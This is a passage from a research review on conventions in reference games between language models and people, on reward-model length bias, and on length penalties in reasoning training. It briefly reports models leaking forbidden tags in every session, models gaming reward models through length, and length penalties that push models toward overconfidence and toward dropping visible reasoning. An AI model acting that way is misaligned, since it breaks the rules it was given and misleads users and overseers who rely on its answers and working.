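| GPT-5.2, no reasoning (the original 18 pairs) | 92.2% | 90.1% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2, simpler prompt | 100% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 100% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% | 91.7% |
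| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 91.7% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| The same two, roles swapped | 83.3% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| The same two, roles swapped | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |

They see no sign of common ground in the games with more reasoning, because accuracy did not rise steadily. That is a strict standard for pairs that started at 92% or 100%, since a single basket changes accuracy by 8.3 points. It seems more important that accuracy no longer fell to 77%. With so few games this could be luck, but the decline may have come mostly from playing without reasoning.

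More reasoning did not reliably make the conversations shorter. The total number of words fell from 1,232 to 1,134 with low effort, rose from 1,287 to 1,467 with medium effort, and fell from 1,981 to 1,809 with high effort. The number of content words in the speaker's descriptions fell from 663 to 327 with high effort but rose from 361 to 540 with medium effort.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger sample. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, 45 pairs of GPT-5 models, set to high reasoning effort, played a tangram game. The pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds but stayed wordy throughout.

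### Why accuracy rose in one study and fell in the other

The two studies agree about length. Without instructions on how to shorten, neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.2 used noticeably fewer words with a copy of itself by the end of the game. They disagree about accuracy, and many differences between the games could explain that:

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for the listener | 10 tangrams | 18 baskets |
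| Roles | Swap after every turn | Stay the same |
| Conversation | One description, then a pick | Free chat |
| Feedback | After every turn | After every round |
| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2, no reasoning |
| Pictures from earlier rounds | Stay in the model's input | Not shown again |

Some of GPT-5.2's mistakes could hardly have happened in the tangram game. The computer highlighted one tangram at a time, so a speaker couldn't go through them in the wrong order. GPT-5 also got feedback on its descriptions after every pick, while GPT-5.2 got it only at the end of the round.

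The missing pictures may have been a bigger handicap. GPT-5.2 could still read its old descriptions but no longer had the pictures they described. A person would remember roughly what the picnic basket looked like, whereas a model has only what is in its input.

Zeng and colleagues may have made this worse by telling GPT-5.2 that feedback from previous rounds "shows DIFFERENT baskets", apparently to stop it from mixing up the rounds. The baskets were actually the same ones in a new order, so a model that took the instruction literally would have had little reason to rely on old descriptions or to shorten them.

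To find out why their results differed, members of both teams later ran the joint experiment in which Zeng and colleagues tried two prompts on pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of GPT-5.5. Half of the 40 games used the "concise but informative" prompt from the first basket study, and the other half used a version of the Humanlike prompt. The researchers kept the earlier pictures in the models' input and made clear that the same baskets came back each round.

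Accuracy was now high with both models and both prompts, so baskets and fixed roles don't inevitably make pairs of models less accurate over time. It isn't clear which of the several changes made since the first basket study solved the problem.

They conclude that the earlier studies disagreed because of their prompts. This makes sense for message length, because GPT-5 had shortened its messages only when Jones and colleagues told it to. It doesn't explain accuracy, since GPT-5 had reached 99% with a prompt that did not make it shorten its messages, and in the joint experiment accuracy was high with either prompt. The difference in accuracy more likely came from the pictures, the corrected instructions or the reasoning setting.

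In the joint experiment, both models stayed wordy with the first prompt even after the misleading sentence about different baskets was corrected, so that sentence wasn't the main reason for the wordiness.

With the adapted Humanlike prompt, GPT-5.5 used 58.8 words to describe all twelve baskets in the first round and 32.7 in the fifth, or fewer than three per basket. By then, every word it used came from the previous round's descriptions, and accuracy was 97.5%. Typical labels were "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". GPT-5.2 also shortened its descriptions, but its accuracy in the last round was lower, at 92.5%. A label such as "dark round basket" was short and stable but could fit more than one basket.

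GPT-5.5 used only about five words per basket even in the first round, whereas people usually start with longer descriptions. Zeng and colleagues note that two copies of one model may agree on a label more easily than two people or two different models would, so descriptions this short might not work with another partner.

The adapted prompt also included a reason for the speaker to be brief: the partner was waiting, and messages took half a second per character to send. This resembles the slow typing in the zop experiment by Kanwal and colleagues, but people in that experiment worked out for themselves when to use the short name. The models' prompt also contained an instruction to use only one or two words in later rounds, so the result can't show whether the delay affected them.

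GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's latest model when the two teams ran this experiment in mid-2026, and no one appears to have published a repeat with newer models. Results change as models improve. In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, five models stayed at 10–30% accuracy over six rounds, despite having the full conversation history and giving first descriptions that seemed largely accurate. GPT-5 and its successors can evidently learn what a partner's descriptions mean, but this improvement alone did not make the models brief.

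### Stable wording at full length

In human conversation, wording usually becomes stable and short together. Short descriptions are easier for people to remember and retype. GPT-5 has every earlier message in its input, so it can copy 56 words without having to remember them. Jones and colleagues suggest that its wording could become stable without getting much shorter because it has this perfect recall and no built-in reason to be concise.

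Stable wording therefore isn't evidence that a model is trying to save effort. The open models that Hua and Artzi tested in 2024 also repeated their first descriptions almost unchanged, and the listener did worse with them than with the stronger models. GPT-5's descriptions were much more useful to its partner, but GPT-5 could also keep its wording stable by copying earlier descriptions.

It is less clear whether GPT-5 ignores the effort of using words or treats it as close to zero. Most pairs in the zop experiment kept using the long names when these took no extra time, and a model that weighed effort against success would do the same if words took it no effort. The tangram game with the original prompt can't distinguish between these possibilities.

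The basket games are better evidence, because Zeng and colleagues told the models to be concise. GPT-5.5 was still wordy, even though it identified the baskets almost perfectly with far fewer words when the prompt explained how to shorten its messages. Most of the extra words were therefore unnecessary, and a speaker who cared much about being concise would have dropped them.

But other parts of the prompt may explain some of the wordiness. Zeng and colleagues told the speaker to describe the features that set each basket apart and to encourage the listener to confirm each placement. They also required it to list similar baskets before every message and plan how to distinguish the target from them. When they dropped the communication advice and the planning step in the earlier follow-up, GPT-5.2 still used 1,055 words in the first round and 1,173 in the fourth, but they ran at most two games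 in that setting.

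## Whether matching words depend on a shared history

Two people who have never met might both call a tangram "the dinosaur" because it looks like one. If they then play a reference game together, they will share words from the first round, before agreeing on anything. Matching words are therefore evidence of a convention only if the match depends on what the two have said to each other.

Researchers who study human conversation have dealt with this by constructing artificial conversations. In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) took two collections of everyday British conversations and interleaved each person's real turns with random turns by other people. In one real conversation, someone says "it looks a good vehicle yeah" and the other person answers "it does very handy". In the artificial version, the answer is "oh we must try it it was so good grilled". On a scale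 from 0 to 1, the random answer scored 0.20 for shared words and the real one scored 0.14.

After accounting for shared words, Healey and colleagues found that people repeated the grammar of their partner's last turn less often than chance would predict. They suggest that a useful reply often reuses the other person's words for a new purpose, such as correction or contrast, so good conversation doesn't always mean high overlap.

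### Building pairs that never met

Wang and colleagues used a stricter version of this control on their 45 pairs of GPT-5 models. They compared these with recordings of 42 pairs of people playing a spoken game with a board of 20 coloured tangram pieces. Each round of this game has only one target. A correct pick earns a point and the players swap roles, while a wrong pick loses two points and the round continues.

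People click on the piece they choose. For the models, the researchers put a two-letter tag on each piece, which the players could see but were not allowed to mention to each other. They rejected GPT-4o because it often gave away the tag in difficult rounds. GPT-5 hadn't done this in pilot games at the settings they chose, but in the full experiment a leaked tag ended each of the 45 sessions.

The researchers then built artificial pairs by joining rounds from two different real pairs. The rounds had to match in several ways:

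- **Target:** Both rounds were about the same piece. For people, the same outline was enough, even if the colour or size differed.
- **Position:** The rounds came at nearly the same point in their sessions, at most two rounds apart.
- **Course of the round:** The rounds had a similar number of turns and the same outcome. The program could relax these requirements if it found no better match.

Suppose pair A has to identify the dinosaur in round 7. The speaker describes it, the listener asks a question, the speaker answers and the listener picks the right piece. Pair B had the dinosaur as its target in rounds 3, 8 and 15. Rounds 3 and 15 are too far from round 7, but round 8 is close enough. If pair B also succeeded in round 8 and took about four turns, the program can join the two rounds into one.

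The players in this artificial round have had about the same amount of practice, but not with each other. If pair A says "the dinosaur" and pair B has settled on "the duck", the overlap disappears. If both pairs use the same words, the match must come from something other than a shared history, such as the shape itself or how the speakers usually describe things.

When choosing which pairs to combine, the program picked the closest match for each round but then, oddly, gave priority to the partner pair with the highest total score, which increases with larger differences between rounds. This favours partners with many matching rounds, but it can also favour partners whose rounds match less well. The effect is probably small because of the limits on position. Of the matched rounds, 82% for GPT-5 and 42% for humans had exactly the same round number, and only one match in each group was two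 rounds apart.

### What happened to the overlap

Wang and colleagues measured overlap as the share of turns that contained at least one word or phrase used by both members of a pair. They used software to find these shared expressions, ignoring very common words and grouping close variants.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with a shared expression, real pairs | About one in five | 97.9% |
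| Turns with a shared expression, artificial pairs | Very few | 98.2% |
| Odds ratio, real against artificial | 6.85 | 1.26 (not significant) |
| Content words late in the session, compared with the start | About 30% | About 90% |
| Speaker's words, first to second mention of a piece | 29.0 to 15.3 | 71.7 to 69.1 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 20% of turns contain a shared expression, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Dividing those odds by 6.85 gives about 0.036, which is a probability of 3.5%. So removing the shared history removed most of the overlap between people. In 13 of the 21 artificial human pairs, the software found no shared expressions.

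One weakness of the human comparison is that the real pairs spoke 244 turns on average and the artificial pairs only 45. A pair that talks for longer builds up more shared expressions, and any turn that contains one counts, so some of the difference must come from length. But in the real pairs, the share of turns with a shared expression also rose from about 10% in the first few rounds to over 30% by round 30, while in the artificial pairs it stayed near zero. People were evidently building up a common vocabulary as they played.

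GPT-5's words matched those of a partner from another session as closely as those of its real partner. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models coordinated without forming conventions. The models describe shapes in such detail, and in such predictable words, that a copy with no shared history produces much the same description. A model called one piece a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", whereas people used labels such as "the batman".

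### How much a score of 98% can show

The conclusion about length is more secure than the one about overlap. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 tokens and people's about seven. Suppose every word, whether from a person or GPT-5, has an independent 3% chance of belonging to a shared expression. A seven-word turn would then have a 19% chance of containing at least one such word, and a 59-word turn an 83% chance. Length alone could therefore explain most of the difference in overlap between people and GPT-5.

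The score is also already 98% without any shared history, so shared history could barely raise it. If GPT-5 did adopt a few expressions from its partner, this measure would hardly change. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.99 to 1.61, so a modest effect of shared history is quite possible.

Other counts suggest that shared history has some effect. Real GPT-5 pairs had about 2.5 shared expressions per turn (5,151 in 2,039 turns), while artificial pairs had about 1.6 (815 in 508 turns). This comparison is rough, because longer sessions give more opportunities for a match. Wang and colleagues also found that real pairs reused shared expressions somewhat more intensively in the middle of the session, and they concede that history contributed "marginally".

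Both players in an artificial GPT-5 pair are the same model, so the pair is closer to a person matched with a copy of themselves from another game than to two human strangers. This makes the control good at detecting wording that comes from the model's habits, but it doesn't show how much the wording of two different models, or of a model and a person, would overlap.

### Short sessions, one set of boards and no price on words

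Every GPT-5 session ended with a leaked tag, so the sessions averaged 20 rounds, compared with 78 for people. Each piece was the target 1.7 times on average in a GPT-5 session and 3.9 times in a human one. Comparing the ends of GPT-5 and human sessions therefore puts GPT-5 at a disadvantage, because it had fewer chances to shorten its wording.

Comparing first and second mentions avoids this problem. The second time a piece was the target, people shortened their descriptions by 47%, while GPT-5 shortened its descriptions by less than 4%. GPT-5 might have shortened them more after several further mentions, but people did most of their shortening much earlier.

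The early endings also affect a result that Wang and colleagues interpret as a failure to benefit from history. GPT-5 failed more often later in a session, with the odds of failure tripling for each standard deviation in round number. But it failed 45 of 905 rounds across 45 sessions, which is the number one would expect if the only failed round in each session was the one in which a leaked tag stopped the game. Failures would then come last because each one ended its session, whether or not the models had trouble using earlier rounds.

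The same is largely true of the number of turns. People needed 3.9 turns per success in their first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session, while GPT-5 stayed at about two throughout. A round in the models' version normally takes at least two turns, one for the description and one for the listener to signal that it has an answer. GPT-5 started at this minimum, so it couldn't improve.

All 45 GPT-5 pairs saw the same sequence of 80 boards from one human session, though they started at different points. The shared sequence allowed comparisons of the same piece across pairs, but the boards may have contained shapes that were unusually easy or hard to describe.

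The most important limitation for the question of efficiency is that the models faced no penalty for using more words. Their instructions allowed them to communicate as much as they wanted, and a wrong pick lost them two points. In the utility formula, λ was effectively zero, so a speaker maximising utility had no reason to leave out a detail that might help. People had nearly the same instructions, but speaking takes them effort, and their sessions lasted 15 minutes, so finishing a round quickly left time to score more points.

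Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a penalty for length could explain why GPT-5's descriptions stayed long. They argue that it can't explain why the wording was no more similar in real pairs than in artificial ones, because even long descriptions could have used expressions that a pair had developed together. That is true in principle, but the long descriptions also pushed the overlap in wording to its ceiling, so the lack of a penalty may have hidden the effect they were looking for.

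### Matching the style of a conversation

Outside reference games, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) tested whether models pick up the style of the person they are talking to. Each model saw at least the first five turns of an existing conversation and then wrote the next turn in place of the original speaker. The conversations came from film scripts, radio interviews and dialogues written for English learners.

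They compared each reply with the turn just before it, by the other speaker, in four respects: its length, its use of function words such as articles and pronouns, the names it repeated and the share of words that were new. For length, the score was

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two turns. If someone writes 10 words and the reply also has 10, the score is 1. If the reply has 30, it is 1 − 20/40, or 0.5. Blevins and colleagues calculated the same scores for the reply that the person had actually given, and for a random turn from another conversation. The random turn shows how much similarity to expect by chance, much like the artificial pairs, while the human reply shows how much a person would match in exactly the same place.

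The 16 models were versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Pairing each model with each of the three dialogue collections gave 48 combinations. Models matched the previous turn's length significantly more than people did in 30 of these combinations, and used significantly fewer new words than people did in 38. They repeated names more than people did in 17.

Chat-trained models mostly matched less than models trained only to predict text, except that they repeated names more. This suggests that this kind of matching comes from prediction and not from learning to be helpful in conversation. Larger models also matched slightly less on most measures, but the trend was not statistically significant, even though the abstract lists it among the main findings.

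Blevins and colleagues suggest that models match words because their training text is usually consistent in style, often with a single author per document. A model will usually predict such text better if it continues in the same style. This form of imitation doesn't require a conversation partner, since the model would do the same when continuing an essay.

Some of the matching isn't a response to the conversation. The largest text-only Llama model used fewer quantifiers, such as "some" and "many", than people did, whether or not the previous turn contained one. It still appeared to match people's use of them unusually well, because only 27% of the turns contained a quantifier and a speaker who hardly ever uses them will match most turns by default. The researchers also limited replies to 40 tokens, which must have helped the models match the short turns in the films and the learners' conversations.

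### Real chats and simulated phone calls

In a follow-up, Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real conversations between users and older versions of ChatGPT in eight languages. The measure was how much more likely one side was to use a word when the other side had just used it:

P(reply contains the word | previous turn contains it) − P(reply contains the word)

For common nouns in English, this was 0.44 for ChatGPT replying to users and 0.14 for users replying to ChatGPT. Between people, it was 0.10 to 0.13 in two other collections. So users repeated ChatGPT's nouns about as much as people repeat each other's, but ChatGPT repeated its users' nouns far more.

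Part of this may be due to the kind of conversation. If someone asks why a "function" in their code doesn't work, it's hard to answer without the word "function". Subtracting the overall rate doesn't remove this effect, because most other conversations are about something else. The matching also showed no consistent trend from turn to turn, whereas a convention should strengthen as a conversation goes on.

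Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, came closer to using the artificial-pair control. They analysed 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o and compared each turn with the partner's previous turn and with a random turn from another conversation. GPT-4o's function words were more similar to its own user's than to those in the random turns. The gap was largest in its first reply, at 0.171, and averaged 0.068 over the next ten, with no further change. GPT-4o seems to have adjusted to the user's opening message and made no further adjustment after that.

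Chen and colleagues found the opposite in recorded phone calls, where people were slightly less similar to their own partner than to strangers. But the random turns could be about any topic, while Wang and colleagues' artificial pairs were always about the same piece. GPT-4o's apparent adaptation to its user may therefore partly be adaptation to the subject.

Models also match each other a lot when they play both sides of a conversation. Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, had four models produce imitations of phone calls between strangers, with the same topics and kinds of speakers as in 200 real calls. They measured how similar successive turns were in meaning, grammar and wording, and compared the first five pairs of turns on the topic with the next five:

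| Speakers | Meaning | Grammar | Wording | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.57 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.03 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.08 to 0.10 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.04 | 84 |
| Vicuna | 0.57 to 0.55 | 0.14 to 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.04 | 17 |
| Wayfarer | 0.62 to 0.61 | 0.18 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.02 | 19 |

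The figures for GPT-4 and Claude come from the first of two sets of instructions, but the second gave similar results for meaning and grammar. Vicuna and Wayfarer, a version of Llama trained on role-play, were much closer to people. But they wrote each call all at once, while GPT-4 and Claude wrote one turn at a time, so it isn't clear whether the models or the procedure caused the difference.

Mayor and colleagues think that much of the similarity comes from a habit of agreeing. GPT-4 began 24% of its turns with "absolutely" and used "I couldn't agree more" in another 7.5%. Two speakers who both do this will score as highly similar from the start, before learning anything about each other. The experiment had no artificial pairs made up of speakers from different calls, so it can't show how much of the similarity would remain without a shared history.

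GPT-4 and Claude became more similar in meaning and grammar as the calls went on, and were among the most similar speakers in any of the experiments. But their turns were several times longer than people's, so this similarity was not a sign of efficient communication.

### Style, wording and what a partner knows

Similar words can come from at least three kinds of behaviour, and they have different consequences for efficiency.

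Speakers may copy a partner's style, which can shorten their messages only if the partner's messages are short. A model that matches length will write more to a wordy partner than to a brief one, even if both need the same information. If a human partner's messages get shorter over the rounds of a game, such a model might appear to be learning to communicate efficiently when it is only matching the partner's length.

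A speaker may also reuse their own earlier wording. Blevins and colleagues had a model take one speaker's place in a conversation and compared its first reply with all the earlier turns. The reply generally resembled that speaker's turns more than the other speaker's, and the same was true of human replies. The model was continuing a particular speaker's style as well as responding to the latest message. Such reuse doesn't by itself save words, as GPT-5's long but stable descriptions showed.

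Adapting to what a partner knows is the behaviour most directly related to efficiency. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, describe a 1987 experiment in which people discussing postcards of New York used only place names when they believed their partner was a New Yorker, and fuller descriptions otherwise. A name is shorter, but it works only if the listener knows the place.

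In a reference game, the most useful thing a partner knows is usually what the pair has already said. The change in length from first to second mention is therefore better evidence about efficiency than the overlap scores, even if GPT-5 had no incentive to use fewer words.

Copying a partner's words can't always be distinguished from adapting to what the partner knows. Wu and Cai cite experiments in which people reused the expressions of a child or a non-native speaker more than those of a native adult. People also reused a computer's words more when its start-up screen presented it as a basic system. They seem to have copied these partners' words because they could be confident the partners understood them. But Jones and colleagues point out that simpler mechanisms, such as preferring whichever word has come up most often, could also make partners more alike. Either explanation is consistent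 with a model repeating its partner's words.

Partners can also communicate efficiently while using quite different words. In the basket game, a human listener's "got it" was a sufficient reply even though it shared no words with the speaker's description. GPT-5.2 often repeated the description, which would raise an overlap score but make the conversation longer.

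## Training that rewards or penalises length

GPT-5's 56-word descriptions may owe something to the way developers train chatbots. Many models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called raters compare pairs of answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score R:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

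Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score includes no deduction for the effort of reading, so length counts against an answer only if raters mark it down for being long. Raters have more often favoured longer answers, perhaps because a longer answer usually contains more information and looks thorough even when it doesn't.

### How a slight preference for length grew

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three collections of preference data. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the recorded preference 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time, not much better than chance. But reward models trained on these data relied on length far more heavily. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score ranged from 0.55 to 0.72.

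When Singhal and colleagues trained a Llama model on the scores for general questions, its answers grew from 100 tokens to 230. To find out how much of the higher score came from length, they sorted the answers into groups of similar length and compared scores within each group. Only 2% of the gain remained. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length, but only 15% remained in a version that stayed closer to the original model. For technical questions, about half of the gain remained.

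They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On the general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. The longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer still, so training for length must have changed something else about the answers as well.

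Automatic judges also favoured longer answers. AlpacaEval, a popular test of chatbots, used a version of GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with a baseline model's. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model's ordinary answers with those it gave when asked to be concise or detailed. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%.

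Their correction fits a statistical model in which the chance of winning depends on which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is and how much the two answers differ in length. Setting the length difference to zero estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. With this correction, the baseline's results ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the test's ranking of models agreed better with one based on votes by human users. However, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length could still move one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29%.

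In the utility formula, a judge with this bias has a negative λ, because an extra word raises the score even if the reader learns nothing new from it. Training a model on such a judge's scores therefore rewards longer responses.

### Newer reward models can have the opposite bias

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a test of AI judges on 50 pairs of answers, where the longer answer in each pair added filler but no new facts. Three judges favoured the longer answers, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. The same judges nearly always recognised when a shorter answer was missing something, so they were not judging by length alone.

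In other cases the effect of length is now modest. In the *PIKA* (2025) training data, a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The preferred answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The longest answer won 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference.

Some developers have overcorrected for reward models' preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems with three kinds of answer: a wrong one, a correct one of about the same length, and a correct one nearly three times as long. An unbiased model should score a correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whatever its length. An older model did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove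 this preference, did worse when the correct answer was long, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above it.

A general bias towards either long or short responses doesn't make for efficient communication. A reader who already understands the method may need only the result, while a beginner may need every step. A reward model with either bias will score responses wrongly for one of these readers.

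### A length penalty on answers for readers

A developer can also subtract a penalty from the reward model's score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with

reward = reward model's score − λ · tokens / 100

and set λ to 0, 4 or 8. With λ at 4, a 150-token answer loses 6 points and a 50-token answer loses 2. The longer answer is then worth writing only if the reward model scores it more than 4 points higher.

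The answers got shorter, as intended. But the model also became overconfident and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when λ was 0, so the penalty must have caused both problems.

Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a bias shifting from length to certainty. Once the model could no longer raise its score by writing more, training pushed it towards sounding certain. This is plausible because Fein and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" also adds tokens, so the length penalty lowers the score further.

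Such a phrase may be among the most useful parts of the answer to a reader. Dropping it saves effort but makes the answer easier to misjudge. The problem was more severe for the speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained on word count alone, whose listeners could no longer tell which picture it meant. The Llama model was still rewarded for quality, but its reward model predicts which answer a rater would like and doesn't check whether a reader ends up with the right belief.

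Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind. None reported the evidence needed to tell whether the correction had removed a bias or only moved it.

### Reasoning text has no listener

Much recent work on length concerns a different kind of text, the working that reasoning models write out before they give an answer. This working often runs to thousands of tokens, and developers want it shorter because every token takes time and computing power.

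The utility formula applies here too, but "success" now means that the final answer is correct. People sometimes read the working, but the reward doesn't depend on whether they can follow it. A model could therefore save tokens by writing notes that only it can use, or by leaving the working out. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that under one length penalty the reasoning text disappeared from some responses.

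Each problem also stands alone, so the model has no partner with whom to build a shared vocabulary. Shorter reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to communicate efficiently. It is more useful as evidence of what models learn when developers penalise token use, since researchers have tried several kinds of penalty and measured the results.

### A bonus for short solutions

The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe how a Chinese reasoning model's working grew much longer during reinforcement learning. They responded by adding a length bonus to the reward. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets

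bonus = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

where "shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts. A wrong answer can lose points under this formula but never gain any.

Suppose four attempts take 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and only the first and third are correct. The formula gives 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. The second attempt is wrong, so its bonus becomes 0. Training multiplies the resulting numbers by a weight and adds them to the reward for correctness.

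The bonus depends on how the lengths of the attempts compare, so the penalty for each extra token varies. If two attempts took 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, they would get 0.5 and −0.5, and ten tokens would matter as much as 4,000 do in the example. The bonus also discourages long attempts at problems that the model can't yet solve, where it might need to reason more.

The Kimi Team added the penalty only after a period of ordinary training, because it could slow early learning. Rita and colleagues had delayed the penalty on their small networks for much the same reason. Later, the team combined the bonus with a stricter limit on length to produce a short-reasoning version of the model. This version solved 60.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, using 3,272 tokens on average. The full-length version solved 77.5%. The team also tried preference pairs that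 favoured the shortest correct solution, similar to the pairs Vaduguru and colleagues used for messages, but reinforcement learning used fewer tokens for the same accuracy.

### A budget in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user decide how long the model should reason. They added a sentence such as "Think for 1000 tokens" to each maths problem, with a different number each time, and trained a small model with

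reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, − α · |budget − tokens used|

They set α to 0.0003, so missing the budget by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3. Further training produced a second model that treats the budget as a maximum. It gets nothing for a wrong answer, and for a correct one it gets

reward = 0.5 + α · (budget − tokens used), kept between 0 and 1

With a budget of 1,000 tokens and the same α, the two formulas give:

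| Attempt | Exact budget | Maximum budget |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 600 tokens | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

Under an exact budget of 1,000 tokens, a model that has found the answer after 600 gets a higher reward for writing another 400 than for saving effort by stopping.

The average length was within about 3% of the budget on maths problems, but off by 20–40% on unfamiliar kinds of question. The exact-budget model was about one percentage point less accurate than a similar model trained without budgets. The maximum-budget model was as accurate as the model trained without budgets, and in some cases used half as many tokens as the exact-budget model. Other developers have adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean reasoning model with both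 rewards and budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

With small budgets, the solution after the reasoning often contained only the final answer. This did not affect the reward, but a student trying to understand the method would have learned less from it.

Unlike the speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained, these models have information about length in their input and change their behaviour when it changes. But a budget specifies how much to write, not the downside of each extra token, and a model can follow it without weighing that downside against what the token adds.

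### Brevity, obedience or a trade-off

A model that reasons more briefly after training may have learned any of at least three things. If it learned a fixed preference for brevity, its reasoning would shrink by about the same proportion on every problem. If it learned to follow a token budget, its reasoning would be the same length on every problem. If it learned to trade length against accuracy, it would shorten its reasoning most on easy problems, where extra tokens add little to the chance of a correct answer.

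Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, tested several models in a way that helps to tell these apart. They gave them maths problems of widely varying difficulty and divided the average number of tokens on the hardest 30% by the average on the easiest 30%:

| Model | How training treated length | Hard-to-easy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | No length penalty | 2.41 |
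| L1, exact budget | Match the stated number | 1.01 |
| L1, maximum budget | Stay below the stated number | 1.36 |
| ThinkPrune | A limit that tightens in stages | 2.81 |
| R1-Alpha | A penalty on correct answers that are longer than average | 4.57 |
| Adaptive Length Penalty | A higher price per token on easy problems | 5.35 |

The baseline for ThinkPrune's ratio of 2.81 is the untrained ratio of 2.41, since hard problems take more steps even for a model that hasn't been trained to be brief. Cutting all reasoning by half would leave the ratio unchanged, so ThinkPrune's result looks much like a fixed preference for brevity. The exact-budget model plainly followed its budget, writing about as much for an easy problem as for a hard one, and had lost the sensitivity to difficulty of DeepScaleR, the model it was trained from.

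Aggarwal and Welleck write that the maximum-budget model adjusts the number of tokens it uses to the difficulty of the problem. But Xiang and colleagues found that it did this less than DeepScaleR did, and that in some tests it used fewer tokens on the hardest problems than on those of medium difficulty.

The model with the highest ratio came from the method that Xiang and colleagues had developed themselves. During training, the model tries each problem several times, and the price of a token is proportional to the share of attempts that succeed. With 16 attempts, a token costs 16 times as much on a problem the model always solves as on one it solves once or never. The results, with at most 4,096 tokens per attempt, were:

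| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (easiest) | 2,326 | 646 | 81% | 80% |
| OlympiadBench | 3,309 | 2,107 | 47% | 51% |
| AIME (hardest) | 3,906 | 2,254 | 22% | 24% |

The trained model used 72% fewer tokens on the easiest test and 42% fewer on the hardest, which fits a trade-off better than uniform brevity. But the claim that the method reallocates the saved tokens to difficult problems is misleading, because the model used fewer tokens on those too.

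The limit of 4,096 tokens also distorts the comparison. On AIME, the original model used 3,906 tokens on average, so many of its attempts must have reached the limit. Without the limit, the model would have used more tokens on hard problems and its ratio would have been higher than 2.41. The limit may also explain why accuracy seemed to improve, because an attempt that runs out of tokens can't give an answer. Small differences between the ratios are also hard to interpret because some of the other models had different starting points and training data.

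Xiang and colleagues conclude that their model has internalised difficulty. It used about 500 tokens on the easiest MATH-500 problems and nearly 3,000 on the hardest, so it evidently responds to something about each problem. But a model that keeps working until it finds an answer would also write more about problems it finds hard. In this method, the training program, rather than the model, also sets a smaller penalty per token on hard problems. A speaker following the utility formula would keep λ the same and write more only where more words helped. The trained model could have learned a simpler habit, such as stopping early when a problem looks familiar.

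The training also removed some checking along with the padding. The trained model's reasoning was about half as long as before, but phrases that signal checking, such as "verify", appeared only a third as often per solution. This did little harm on these tests, but the experiments covered only mathematics, so it is unclear whether it would matter on problems where mistakes are harder to spot.

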